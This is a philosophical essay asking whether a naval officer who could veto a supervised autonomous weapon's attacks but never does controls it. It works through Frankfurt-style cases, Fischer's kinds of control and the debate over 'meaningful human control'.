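# Does a Supervisor Who Could Stop a Weapon but Never Does Control It? Actual Guidance and the Unused Power to Intervene

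## A supervisor who can stop a weapon and never does

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human supervisor watches it and can stop it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing one. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers dispute whether the supervisor controls the weapon, and the dispute is hardest to resolve when the supervisor could stop every attack and never does.

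Suppose a warship spends six months guarding merchant ships in a strait where an enemy launches missiles and drones at them. The ship's defensive system runs in automatic mode: it finds incoming objects, chooses which to attack, and fires. The same officer sits at the console whenever the mode is on. Before each shot, the display marks the target, and the officer has a few seconds to press a button that cancels the shot. By the end of the deployment, the system has engaged 200 targets and the officer has never pressed the button. The ship's log would look the same whether the officer studied every target and agreed with the system each time, or stopped studying them in the second week.

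### The steps of an engagement

Each of those engagements runs through five steps.

1. Detect. Radar or another sensor picks up an object.
2. Identify. The system compares the object's speed, height, course and radio response with criteria that people loaded beforehand, and classes it as hostile or not.
3. Select. From the hostile objects the system picks one to attack and ranks it against the others.
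4. Release. The system launches a missile or opens fire.
5. Strike. The missile or shell travels to the target and detonates. A guided missile corrects its own course on the way.

"Override" covers both a veto and an abort. A veto stops the attack before release. In practice, the officer can use it only after the system has selected a target, because until then there is nothing in particular to refuse. An abort stops the attack between release and strike, which many weapons do not allow. Scharre and Horowitz contrast the Block IV Tomahawk, a cruise missile that its operators can redirect in flight through a communications link, with "fire and forget" munitions, which nobody can recall after launch. An officer supervising a ship's rapid-firing defensive gun can veto an attack but not abort it.

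If the radar first picks up a missile at 20 kilometres and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it reaches the ship in 67 seconds. All five steps have to fit into that time, and the officer has only a small part of it in which to veto.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, each attack needs a person's approval, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without approval unless the supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop the weapon after launch. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it finds.

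The officer on the warship is on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz put the American ship-based Aegis system in the same class. They write that its supervisors know which targets the system is engaging and can halt it, but "do not make a positive decision to engage specific targets".

Other definitions have the same form. Wood (2026) gives the human on the loop "persistent override power". Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), has an operator "who can override the robots' actions". All of these definitions depend on what the supervisor can do, whether or not the supervisor ever does it, so an officer who vetoed fifty targets and an officer who vetoed none are equally on the loop. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, objects to the whole "loop" vocabulary partly because it sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so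 it makes no difference whether the person is paying attention.

He also complains that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The warship can be redescribed in the same way, since someone aboard switched on the automatic mode and was in the loop for that decision.

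### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which now dominates the debate, arose from dissatisfaction with mere human presence. It comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on the legal control of weapons. The British government had told Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them using its own sensors, and that such an attack could be entirely legal. If both statements were British policy, "human control" could mean very little. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements: adequate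 information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human operator to initiate the attack; and accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack.

If each of the 200 engagements is an attack, the officer on the warship initiated none of them and so seems to fail the second requirement. One could reply that the whole period in automatic mode was a single attack, and that switching the mode on was the positive action. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but it held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. It is hard to count engagements with 200 targets over six months as one attack.

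Article 36 mentions such systems, citing ship-mounted anti-missile weapons, and reports the usual argument that they are lawful because the operator understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they run. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be. In the Commons debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said the government's position was that a few defensive systems could run automatically but that a person always helped to set the parameters. Article 36 had already called that insufficient on its own. Wood defends nearly the opposite view. He argues that a person who carefully sets a weapon's target criteria, area and duration controls it meaningfully even if nobody can intervene afterwards, and that requiring direct control of every individual attack would outlaw missile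 defences that have been in service for decades.

The standard illustration of why a human's presence is not enough is a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, not knowing what the weapon it fires is aimed at. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, use it to show what the word "meaningful" excludes, even though a human fires the weapon each time. Article 36 (2015) likewise asked for more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, has two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not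 control in any substantive sense.

The person in the light-bulb case acts without judgement, whereas the officer on the warship may judge without acting, a case the early papers discuss less. Roff and Moyes come closest to addressing it. They ask for timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention, and they want anyone who fails to intervene to be identifiable, so that others can hold that person to account. Horowitz and Scharre do not require intervention in each attack. Their three components are informed and conscious decisions about the use of the weapon, enough information to judge whether that use is lawful, and a tested design with trained operators. They regard existing missile defences as under human control, which people exercise through the rules of engagement, the decision to activate the system, and live supervision in case they need to turn it off.

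They also reject a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, that there must always be a way to suspend or abort an attack quickly. They point out that nobody can call back a thrown rock, yet it would be strange to say that nobody has ever controlled one. This is a good argument against requiring a way to abort, but it does not apply to the veto, since the thrower can always decline to throw.

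In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control". This left it unclear whether humans were meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. States have since endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but the consensus stops there, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Wood reports that by 2025 the United Nations expert group on these weapons had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which still leaves the same thing undefined.

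### The control condition

Much of the interest in control comes from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which philosophers call the control condition. If a sudden stop throws a bus passenger against a stranger, for example, the passenger has not wronged the stranger. Control is not sufficient for responsibility, because someone in full control may still have been blamelessly ignorant of what would follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply the condition to weapons. If nobody has the right kind of control over an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame for its wrongful killings, a problem known as the responsibility gap. They argue that simple causal influence will not close the gap, since criminal responsibility usually also requires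 knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Philosophers disagree about which kind of control the condition requires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish guidance control, in which an action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive decision process, from regulative control, which adds the power to act otherwise.

### Two simple answers

On one view, the officer did not control the weapon, because control depends on what actually produced and steered each attack. All 200 engagements would have run exactly as they did without the officer at the console. The best reason for this view is that control should help explain what happened, and an unused power seems to explain none of it. An investigator who wanted to know why the system fired on a certain drone but not on a fishing boat would look at the radar returns, the identification criteria and the settings, and would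 not need to consider the veto button.

Under this answer, the machine was not necessarily in control, because people wrote the criteria, and if the officer chose the settings, the officer did some of the steering. But under the same answer, the veto adds nothing to that steering.

The rival answer is that control lies in the power to stop the attack. Suppose a sister ship's weapon had the same settings and attacked the same 200 targets, and its officer also vetoed nothing. But a wire behind that ship's veto button had broken before she left port, and nobody had noticed. The same things steered the attacks on both ships, so if control depends only on steering, the two officers had equal control. Yet if an airliner had strayed into the strait, only the first ship's officer could have saved it. Most people will want to call that a difference in control. Counting a veto only when somebody uses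 it also has an odd consequence. A supervisor with a very good system has no reason to veto anything, and so would lose control of the weapon simply because it worked well.

### Control, responsibility and safety

It is easy to confuse whether the officer controls the weapon with whether the officer is responsible for a wrongful strike, or whether the arrangement is safe enough to use. The phrase "meaningful human control" encourages the confusion because people who use it expect it to cover all three questions. Horowitz and Scharre list three concerns behind the phrase, which are legal accountability, moral responsibility and controllability, by which they mean that a weapon should not be prone to do great harm when it malfunctions.

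Suppose that one of the 200 targets was a civilian aircraft. The officer might have had full control and still deserve no blame, for instance if a hidden sensor fault made the aircraft look like a missile on every display. An officer who was away from the console without leave would have had no control over that strike, but could deserve a good deal of blame for being away. Carelessness also does not show that control was missing. In Wood's example, a man who fires blindly into the air cannot tell where the bullets will land, but he controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence.

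Inferring control from blame is just as risky. DiNapoli borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame whoever was operating a system when it failed. He cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. In its first investigation, the Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

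Safety depends on how often the whole arrangement goes wrong and how badly. A system could be safe without a supervisor in an empty stretch of sea, and dangerous even with an attentive one who has only two seconds to veto. A slow supervisor still has some value. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people watching a missile defence may be unable to prevent a first mistaken engagement, but they can shut the system down before it makes more.

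The officer's clean record is weak evidence that the system is safe. The lack of vetoes could mean that the system made no mistakes or that the officer missed them. Even if someone checked all 200 targets afterwards and found every one hostile, at 95 per cent confidence the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or three wrong targets in the next 200. That calculation also assumes that the next 200 targets resemble the last 200.

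## Jones and Black: a power to intervene that is never used

The best-known argument for disregarding an unused power to intervene comes from the philosophy of free will. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) set out to refute what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, which almost every philosopher then accepted. It holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The principle has intuitive appeal. If a bully forces a boy to steal a classmate's lunch, we stop blaming the boy, and the natural explanation is that he had no choice.

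Frankfurt thought that this explanation confuses making an act unavoidable with bringing it about. In ordinary cases of coercion or hypnosis, the same circumstance does both. But a circumstance could do only the first, and we need such a case to tell which one matters for responsibility.

Frankfurt first imagined a man who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt judged him just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. One could object that the man had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example to remove every alternative.

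### Black's plan

Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and does nothing unless Jones is going to decide on something else. In that case, Black intervenes to ensure that Jones both decides and acts as Black wishes. Frankfurt leaves the method open. Black could use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers can choose whichever would, on their own theory, leave Jones unable to do otherwise.

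Jones decides for reasons of his own to do what Black wants, and does it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but according to Frankfurt, he is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. If Frankfurt is right, the principle of alternate possibilities is false.

Frankfurt's reason for this verdict matters more for weapons than the verdict does. Black's readiness to intervene made Jones's action unavoidable, but it "could have been subtracted from the situation without affecting what happened" or why it happened. Frankfurt argued that a fact that does not help explain what someone did should carry no weight when we judge their responsibility for it. Under his replacement principle, people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This still excuses the boy with the bully, but not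 Jones.

### The learner driver and two kinds of control

Frankfurt's example has inspired many others, known as Frankfurt-style cases, some of which are less strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) quotes one from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book. Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, which suits the instructor, who does nothing. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and steered the car along the same path.

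Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses driving to separate two kinds of control. In the ordinary case, a driver with a working car turns right but could have turned left. The driver has guidance control insofar as they actually guide the car in a certain way, and regulative control insofar as they also have "the power to guide the car in a different way". Fischer then imagines a hidden steering fault that would make the car veer right if the driver tried to turn elsewhere. The driver turns right, so the fault never comes into play. This driver has guidance control without regulative control, and so does Sally. Fischer says such a driver controls the car but does not have control *over* it.

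Fischer did not always use "control" in both senses. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), he took Frankfurt to have shown that responsibility need not require control at all. He was using "control" to mean the power to do otherwise, which Jones lacks. By 1997 he recognized two kinds of control, and on that account Jones has one and lacks the other. Any dispute over whether a supervisor "controls" a weapon will be partly about which of these uses to adopt.

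Guidance control requires that an action come from a decision process that is moderately reasons-responsive and is the agent's own, so causing something to happen is not enough. To test for reasons-responsiveness, Fischer holds fixed the kind of process that actually produced the action and asks what it would have led to if the agent had had good reason to act differently. He distinguishes three grades of responsiveness.

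- A process is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which the agent has reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- It is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.
- It is moderately responsive if the agent recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern and would act on at least one of them.

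Sally passes the moderate test if she would see a closed road, an oncoming lorry or a change of destination as a reason not to turn right, and would not turn in at least one of those cases. The instructor would then have overruled her, but this doesn't affect the result, because the test concerns only the process that actually operated, and overruling her would have involved a different one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that, on the book's account, the process is the agent's own only if the agent has taken responsibility for it. This means recognising, on suitable evidence, that one's decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame one for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for relying on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards.

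For an agent to control a consequence, such as a car ending up in a ditch, Fischer also requires that the consequence be sensitive to how the agent moves, so that a different movement would have led to a different result. In checking this, he sets aside anything that did not occur but would have caused the same result by another route. He can therefore say that Jones has guidance control of an outcome that Black would have secured anyway.

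### Where the supervisor stands

The officer on the warship is in the position of Black, or of the driving instructor, rather than Jones, even though the officer is the human being in the example. The defensive system picks the target and fires, so it has the role of Jones, whose decision produces the act. The officer has a power to intervene that would be used only if the system were about to do something unwelcome.

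| Case | What produces the outcome | Who stands ready | What intervening would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's case | Jones's decision | Black | Make Jones do the same thing |
| The learner driver | Sally's steering | The instructor | Send the car the same way |
| The warship | The system's selection of a target | The officer | Cancel the attack |

The match is imperfect in two ways. First, unlike Jones, a missile system cannot bear responsibility. Frankfurt's verdict is easy to accept partly because Jones is responsible, so nobody needs to ask what Black should answer for. If the officer is as uninvolved as Black, then nobody present at the attack is responsible for it, which is the responsibility gap again. The gap gives people a reason to want the officer to have had control, but it is not evidence that the officer did.

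The last column of the table shows the other difference. Black's power guarantees the act, because Jones will do it whether or not Black steps in. Each of the 200 engagements, however, could happen only if the officer did not press the button, so the attacks depended on the officer's behaviour in a way that Jones's act did not depend on Black's. The instructor is somewhere in between, because in the story the instructor would only have sent the car to the right, though a real instructor could also have braked.

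A veto also gives the officer less power than Black has. Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that if Black did take over Jones's brain, the resulting act would be Black's and not Jones's, just as we blame a policeman and not his baton for a blow. He also considers a milder Black, who grabs the wheel just long enough to take the right exit and then lets Jones drive on. In both versions Black can direct what happens, while the officer can only press a button to stop the weapon.

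### Is an unused veto regulative control?

Even if the weapon has something like guidance, an officer who has only a veto does not have regulative control as Fischer defines it. Regulative control is the power to guide something in a *different* way, which assumes that the person is already guiding it. An ordinary driver has it because the driver is steering right and could steer left. The officer is not guiding the attack, and could use the veto only to stop it, not to move it to another target.

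The answer changes if we ask about the officer's own conduct. According to Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, people have control over their behaviour when more than one path is open to them. At each engagement the officer has two paths, to press the button or not. Suppose the officer studies the target, judges it hostile and leaves the button alone. The officer is then guiding the decision to hold back, and could have decided the other way, so the officer has regulative control over holding back. Since the attack goes ahead only if the officer holds back, there is a good case that the officer also has regulative control over whether the attack happens. Fischer also extends guidance control to failures to act.

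Now suppose that the officer stopped looking in the second week. The button still works, but there is no decision about this target for the officer to guide, and an airliner on the display would change nothing because the officer would not see it. In both cases the officer has a working veto and does not use it, so whether there was regulative control depends on what the officer was doing while not using it.

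The answer also depends on what "can veto" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man stranded in the wilderness who knows how to drive but has no car. He has the general ability to drive but cannot do so in his present circumstances. Some defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities say that Jones, too, keeps his general ability to do otherwise while Black stands idle, and that the principle never required more than this. Their critics reply that people who care about alternatives usually mean ones open to the person at the time.

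The officer on the sister ship was trained to use the button but, because the wire was broken, had only the general ability to intervene. Even with a working wire, an officer may be unable to stop a mistaken attack if the display is wrong or there is too little time. When a manual describes the supervisor as "able to override the system", this may mean only that the supervisor has the general ability, as the stranded man has the ability to drive.

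### The argument from the unused power

Frankfurt did not discuss whether Black controls anything. His point about subtraction can still be turned into an argument about supervisors.

1. A person controls an attack only by means of something that helps to produce or steer it.
2. Something does not help to produce or steer an attack if, without it, the attack would have happened in the same way and for the same reasons.
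3. Without an unused veto, the attack would have happened in the same way and for the same reasons.
4. So an unused veto does not help to produce or steer the attack.
5. So a supervisor does not control an attack by having a veto that goes unused.

Premise 2 needs the words "in the same way and for the same reasons". Without Jones's decision, Black would have stepped in and the act would still have happened, but by another route. That difference is enough to show that Jones's decision helped to produce the act.

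Premise 3 survives two objections. The first is that the captain would never have switched on the automatic mode without an officer at the button, so the veto helps to explain why there were any attacks at all. But the sister ship's captain also switched the mode on, even though the wire was broken. A captain's *belief* that the veto works explains the decision, whether or not the belief is true. The second, stronger objection concerns design. If engineers loosened the identification criteria because they expected a person to catch the errors, then the planned supervision did shape the attacks. However, it did so through the engineers' expectation, and any control that came with that expectation belongs to the engineers.

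The remaining premise, premise 1, is by far the most disputable. Fischer would accept it for guidance control but reject it for control in general, because he counts having an open alternative as a kind of control, whether or not anyone takes it. Frankfurt himself seems to have rejected it later. Di Nucci points out that in a 1978 paper Frankfurt counts readiness to intervene as part of guidance. The 1969 case cannot prove premise 1 either, because Frankfurt was asking what Jones needs to be responsible and never asked what Black's power amounts to.

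### Someone who acts and someone who stands by

The most damaging objection to the argument starts from that last point. Frankfurt showed, at most, that a person who acts can be responsible without having alternatives. Jones can do without them because his own decision produced the act. Alternatives may still matter when a person made no such decision, just as a salary helps people without savings even though someone with large savings can pay the rent without one. The officer took no part in producing the attack, so the power to stop it may be the only thing that connects the officer to it.

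The fact that Frankfurt dismissed as irrelevant was also an *inability*, whereas the officer's case involves an ability. Jones could not have done otherwise, but this gives him no excuse because it played no part in what he did. A defender of the argument can reply that Frankfurt's reasoning covers both cases, because he says we should give no weight to facts that do not help to explain what happened. But that principle would also require us to ignore an indifferent lifeguard's ability to swim. His ability does not explain why a swimmer drowned, yet we take it into account when we hold him accountable for the death.

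Keith Wyma's childhood memory, which Fischer retells, is a gentler example. When Wyma was four, his father ran beside his bicycle with his arms around him, ready to catch him but not holding him up. Wyma rode straight down the street and afterwards wondered whether he had done it himself. He decided that he had, because he could have faltered badly enough to make his father steady him, and did not. Fischer also credits the boy with the ride, but he thinks the achievement rests on what the boy did, and that the chance to falter adds nothing to it. Neither settles what to say about the father. He did not ride or steer the bicycle, but if the boy had swerved towards the traffic, it would have been up to the father whether the boy reached it.

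I think the objection succeeds, but it establishes only a little. It shows that "the veto gave no control of any kind" does not follow from "the veto did not guide the attack". It gives no positive reason to call the unused power control, so someone who thinks that control must show up in what actually happens can keep premise 1, though they cannot cite Jones and Black as proof.

### The dilemma about the prior sign

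Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet have attacked the Jones case itself. Black has to know in advance what Jones will do, so he needs some earlier sign. Frankfurt suggests a twitch that has always appeared on Jones's face when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting dilemma, which depends on whether the sign determines Jones's decision.

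If the sign determines Jones's decision, many defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities will not grant that Jones is responsible for it. They are libertarians about free will, who think nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determined, and the example cannot persuade them without assuming what they deny. If the sign does not determine the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after giving it, and Black, reassured by the sign, would not have intervened. Jones therefore had a real alternative. Either way, the example does not present someone who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

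Frankfurt's defenders usually reply with a case in which the sign does not determine the decision and the person still has no alternative. In Derk Pereboom's version, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He is so inclined to cheat that he could decide to be honest only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. Nothing determines whether one will, and he might cheat even if it did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect the moral reason and at once make him choose to cheat. No such reason occurs, the device stays idle, and Joe cheats.

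The device watches for a moral reason to occur to Joe, which would have to happen before he could choose honestly, so it does not have to predict his choice. Nothing determined his decision in advance, because a moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment until he made it. Yet he could not have chosen honestly, because that thought would have set off the device. Ginet and Widerker, among others, have criticised this reply too. Its weak point seems to be that Joe could at least have thought of the moral reason. Fischer dismisses the power to show a different involuntary sign as "too thin a reed" to support responsibility, which is convincing for a twitch but less so for a moral thought.

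Other defenders drop the sign and imagine that every path in Jones's brain except the one he takes has been blocked. Critics answer that blocking all the other paths looks very much like determining the choice. Some critics are compatibilists, who believe that determinism and responsibility can coexist. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* takes this view but still argues that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt has fallen for a bad argument.

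The dispute does little to weaken the argument about the unused veto, which uses Frankfurt's test of subtraction but does not depend on Jones being both responsible and without alternatives. The dilemma does threaten the claim that responsibility requires no control beyond guidance control, and any account of weapons that relies on that claim.

### What the supervisor must see before release

Like Black, a naval officer supervising a weapon needs a sign that comes early enough to act on. The officer's equivalent of the twitch is the mark that appears on the display when the system selects a target. Frankfurt can stipulate that Black is "an excellent judge of such things", but nobody can stipulate this about a real officer. Suppose the mark appears eight seconds before launch, and the officer takes two seconds to notice it, four to check the object against a list of civilian flights and one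 to press the button. That leaves one second. If two marks appear together, the officer finishes the second check after ten seconds, two seconds after the system has fired.

The officer also needs to know more than Black, who only has to find out what Jones will do. The officer has to find out both what the system will do and whether that would be a mistake. The mark shows what the system will do. But if the display uses the same radar data that caused the system's error, the officer can't tell from it whether the action is a mistake, and needs a separate source, such as the flight list or a radio call.

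Determinism, which caused trouble for Jones, is an advantage here. A weapon has no responsibility to lose, so a mark that settles exactly what the weapon will do next does no harm. The danger is a mark that leaves this open. If the system can reorder its targets in the last second and fire at an object it had not marked, an officer who approved of the marked target never had a chance to veto the shot that was fired. A software update that allowed such late changes would weaken the veto even if the button itself stayed the same.

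When the signs of a mistake are unreliable, the officer can do as Pereboom's device does and watch for something that every mistake of a certain kind must involve, rather than waiting for proof of a mistake. If all airliners crossing the strait keep to a published air corridor, an officer who vetoes every shot at an object in the corridor will never let the system shoot one down, however badly the radar has misread it. But the officer will also let through an enemy missile flying down the corridor. Pereboom's device has the same fault, since it would step in even when Joe would have thought of the moral reason and cheated anyway.

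A rule that simple does not need an officer to apply it. Frankfurt noted that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take Black's place without changing the example, and engineers could build the corridor rule into the ship's system as an automatic block. The block would have the same power to stop the same attacks, and it might also go six months without being used. Few people would say that the block put those attacks under human control. Those who hold that the officer's unused veto is human control therefore have to explain what the officer adds to the power to stop an attack. The obvious candidate is judgement about each target.

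## The coasting driver: control by being ready to act

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), published nine years after the Jones case, Frankfurt described a driver who coasts down a hill with gravity alone moving the car. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never brakes or steers. Frankfurt concluded, in a passage Di Nucci quotes, that the driver still guided the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was also "in a position to do so more or less effectively".

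If Frankfurt is right, a person can control something without helping to produce or steer it, so premise 1 of the argument from the unused power is false. The officer who vetoed none of the 200 engagements may then have controlled all of them. The coasting driver is also closer to the warship case than Jones is, because in both a person watches a machine that moves by itself.

### What the driver needs

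Frankfurt wanted to know what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. The leading answer came from Donald Davidson, who held that a movement is an action if the person's desires and beliefs cause it. Davidson also raised the best-known problem with this answer. A climber wants to let go of the rope holding his companion, and is so horrified by this desire that he trembles and loses his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he dropped his companion by accident.

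Frankfurt concluded that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is going on, whatever its history. He started with a wider class, purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive if something stands ready to correct it when outside forces push it off course, and if whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the correction. When a gust pushes a car to the left and the driver steers right, the gust explains the drift but not the steering. The widening of a pupil as the light fades is also purposive, but a mechanism in the body makes that adjustment. In an action, the person makes the adjustments or stands ready to make them.

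A homing missile's flight is purposive by this definition, and the missile's own seeker guides that flight. The officer's readiness to intervene matters only if it adds a person's guidance to the seeker's.

According to Frankfurt, guidance requires being prepared to intervene and being in a position to do so. The officer on the sister ship was prepared to intervene but was not in a position to, because the veto button had a broken wire. A driver coasting downhill stops guiding the car when the brakes and steering fail. For the same reason, an officer who cannot abort a missile stops guiding it at release.

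In Frankfurt's story, the driver leaves the car alone because he is satisfied with its course. To be satisfied, he must have compared where the car is going with where he wants it to go. Frankfurt does not list this comparison as a condition, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is part of guidance or only an incidental detail of the story.

A veto does not fit Frankfurt's account perfectly, because the corrections he has in mind keep the behaviour on course for its goal. A driver who brakes before a bend still reaches the bottom of the hill, whereas an officer who vetoes an attack ends it. The veto makes better sense as a correction to a larger activity, defending the merchant ships without killing anyone who is not attacking them. On that reading, the officer guides the defence, and each shot is part of it. Some of Frankfurt's successors would not need this adjustment. Helen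 Steward's account includes the power to prevent or stop a movement, and Yair Levy requires only that the person be able to stop the movement or continue it intentionally.

### Di Nucci's charge of inconsistency

Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt cannot keep both the driver and Jones. Suppose that Black wants Jones to kill a man called Smith.

1. The 1969 argument needs Jones to be unable to avoid killing Smith. Frankfurt secures this by having Jones kill Smith whether or not Black intervenes.
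2. On the 1978 account, a movement is a person's action only if that person guides it, which requires an ability to intervene in it.
3. If Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones cannot prevent, adjust or stop anything his body does.
4. So if Black intervenes, Jones does not act. Smith dies at Jones's hands, but if anyone kills him, it is Black.
5. So Jones does not kill Smith in both cases, and Frankfurt has not shown that he could not have avoided killing him.

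The last step is open to question, because not killing someone differs from avoiding killing them. If the Earth had exploded just before Jones fired, Jones would not have killed Smith, but nobody would say that he had avoided it. Di Nucci answers that it is up to Frankfurt to show that Jones does not avoid the killing. He adds that Black would intervene only because Jones was going to do something else. Jones would then have been set on not killing Smith and would not have killed him, which seems to be all that avoiding the killing could require.

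Step 3 is easier to resist, since it assumes a complete takeover. Black might instead plant a decision in Jones's mind and withdraw. Jones would then guide his own movements as he found the gun, followed Smith and took aim. Di Nucci replies that Jones would return to his original plan once he regained control, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over. If Black only kept watch, the story would contain a second Frankfurt-style case inside the first. This reply works if Black grabs the steering wheel for a moment, but it works less well if he changes what Jones wants, because Jones then has no contrary plan to return to.

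Even if step 3 fails, the two essays conflict more directly in cases where nobody intervenes. Alfred Mele, who defends a causal theory of action, added a demon to the example of the coasting driver. Carter (2023) retells the story in *The Coast is Not Clear*, a paper for one of Mele's courses, and calls the driver Al. Al is happy to coast and never tries to do anything else. If he had decided to brake, a mind-reading demon would have paralysed him. Mele concludes that Al is coasting purposively although he is in no position to intervene. The demon has the same role as Black. Frankfurt's 1978 conditions imply that the demon's idle presence turns Al's coasting from something Al does into something that happens to him. Frankfurt can hardly accept this, because he said that Black's idle presence makes no difference to what Jones does.

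Carter escapes by rejecting Frankfurt-style cases altogether and keeping the account of guidance. As he points out, Frankfurt himself could not do this.

A defender of Frankfurt might say instead that the 1969 essay is about what makes a person responsible, while the 1978 essay is about what makes a movement an action. This is true, so the essays do not directly contradict each other. But the principle that Frankfurt attacked concerns responsibility for what people have *done*. If doing something requires the ability to intervene in it, then being responsible for having done it also requires that ability, which is an alternative Frankfurt had said responsibility does not need. Supposing that Black stops watching as soon as Jones has decided does not help, because Jones could then halt the killing halfway through, and the killing would no longer be unavoidable.

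The distinction is more useful for the officer than for Frankfurt, since a person can have control without blame or blame without control. Frankfurt's two essays differ sharply on whether the person who stands by guides what happens. In the 1969 essay, one could remove Black from the story without changing anything. Di Nucci remarks in a footnote that on the 1978 account Black seems to take part in the killing even when he never intervenes, because he could have corrected or stopped Jones throughout. The officer is in the same position as Black, so anyone who cites Frankfurt to show that an unused veto is irrelevant has to address his later view that an unused brake is relevant.

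### Breathing and borrowed arms

Frankfurt's later view may count too many things as controlled. *Agentially Controlled Action* groups him with Steward, Levy, Di Nucci and Jing Zhu, who hold what it calls "mere capacity views". On these views, the ability to intervene is enough for control, whether or not anyone uses it. The paper's main objection uses the example of breathing. Sensors in the brainstem and arteries track the gases in the blood, and the brainstem drives the diaphragm to keep those gases in balance. A person can take over at any moment, as a runner who is out of breath does. If the capacity to intervene were enough for control, people would control every breath they took, even while asleep. Yet writers on both sides of the debate use ordinary breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action.

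This case is uncomfortably similar to that of the warship. In both, a subsystem with its own sensors and its own goal does all the work while someone who could override it thinks about other things.

Di Nucci and Levy anticipated the problem and replied that control over such processes is too limited to count, since nobody can stop breathing permanently. *Agentially Controlled Action* responds with the examples of swallowing and posture. Some people with a morbid fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably hold an unnatural posture indefinitely, though they would be miserable. Control over swallowing and posture is not so limited, but ordinary swallowing still isn't an action.

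In another counterexample, the patient's own body does not produce the movement. A physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down, with a grip loose enough for the patient to stop her. The patient would do so if it hurt, but the physiotherapist is the one moving the arm. Adding conditions does not obviously help, because the patient may also intend the movement, know that it is happening and be used to it after years of weekly sessions. An officer could likewise want each attack to go ahead, know about it and have long experience of such attacks, and the system would still be the one that carried it out.

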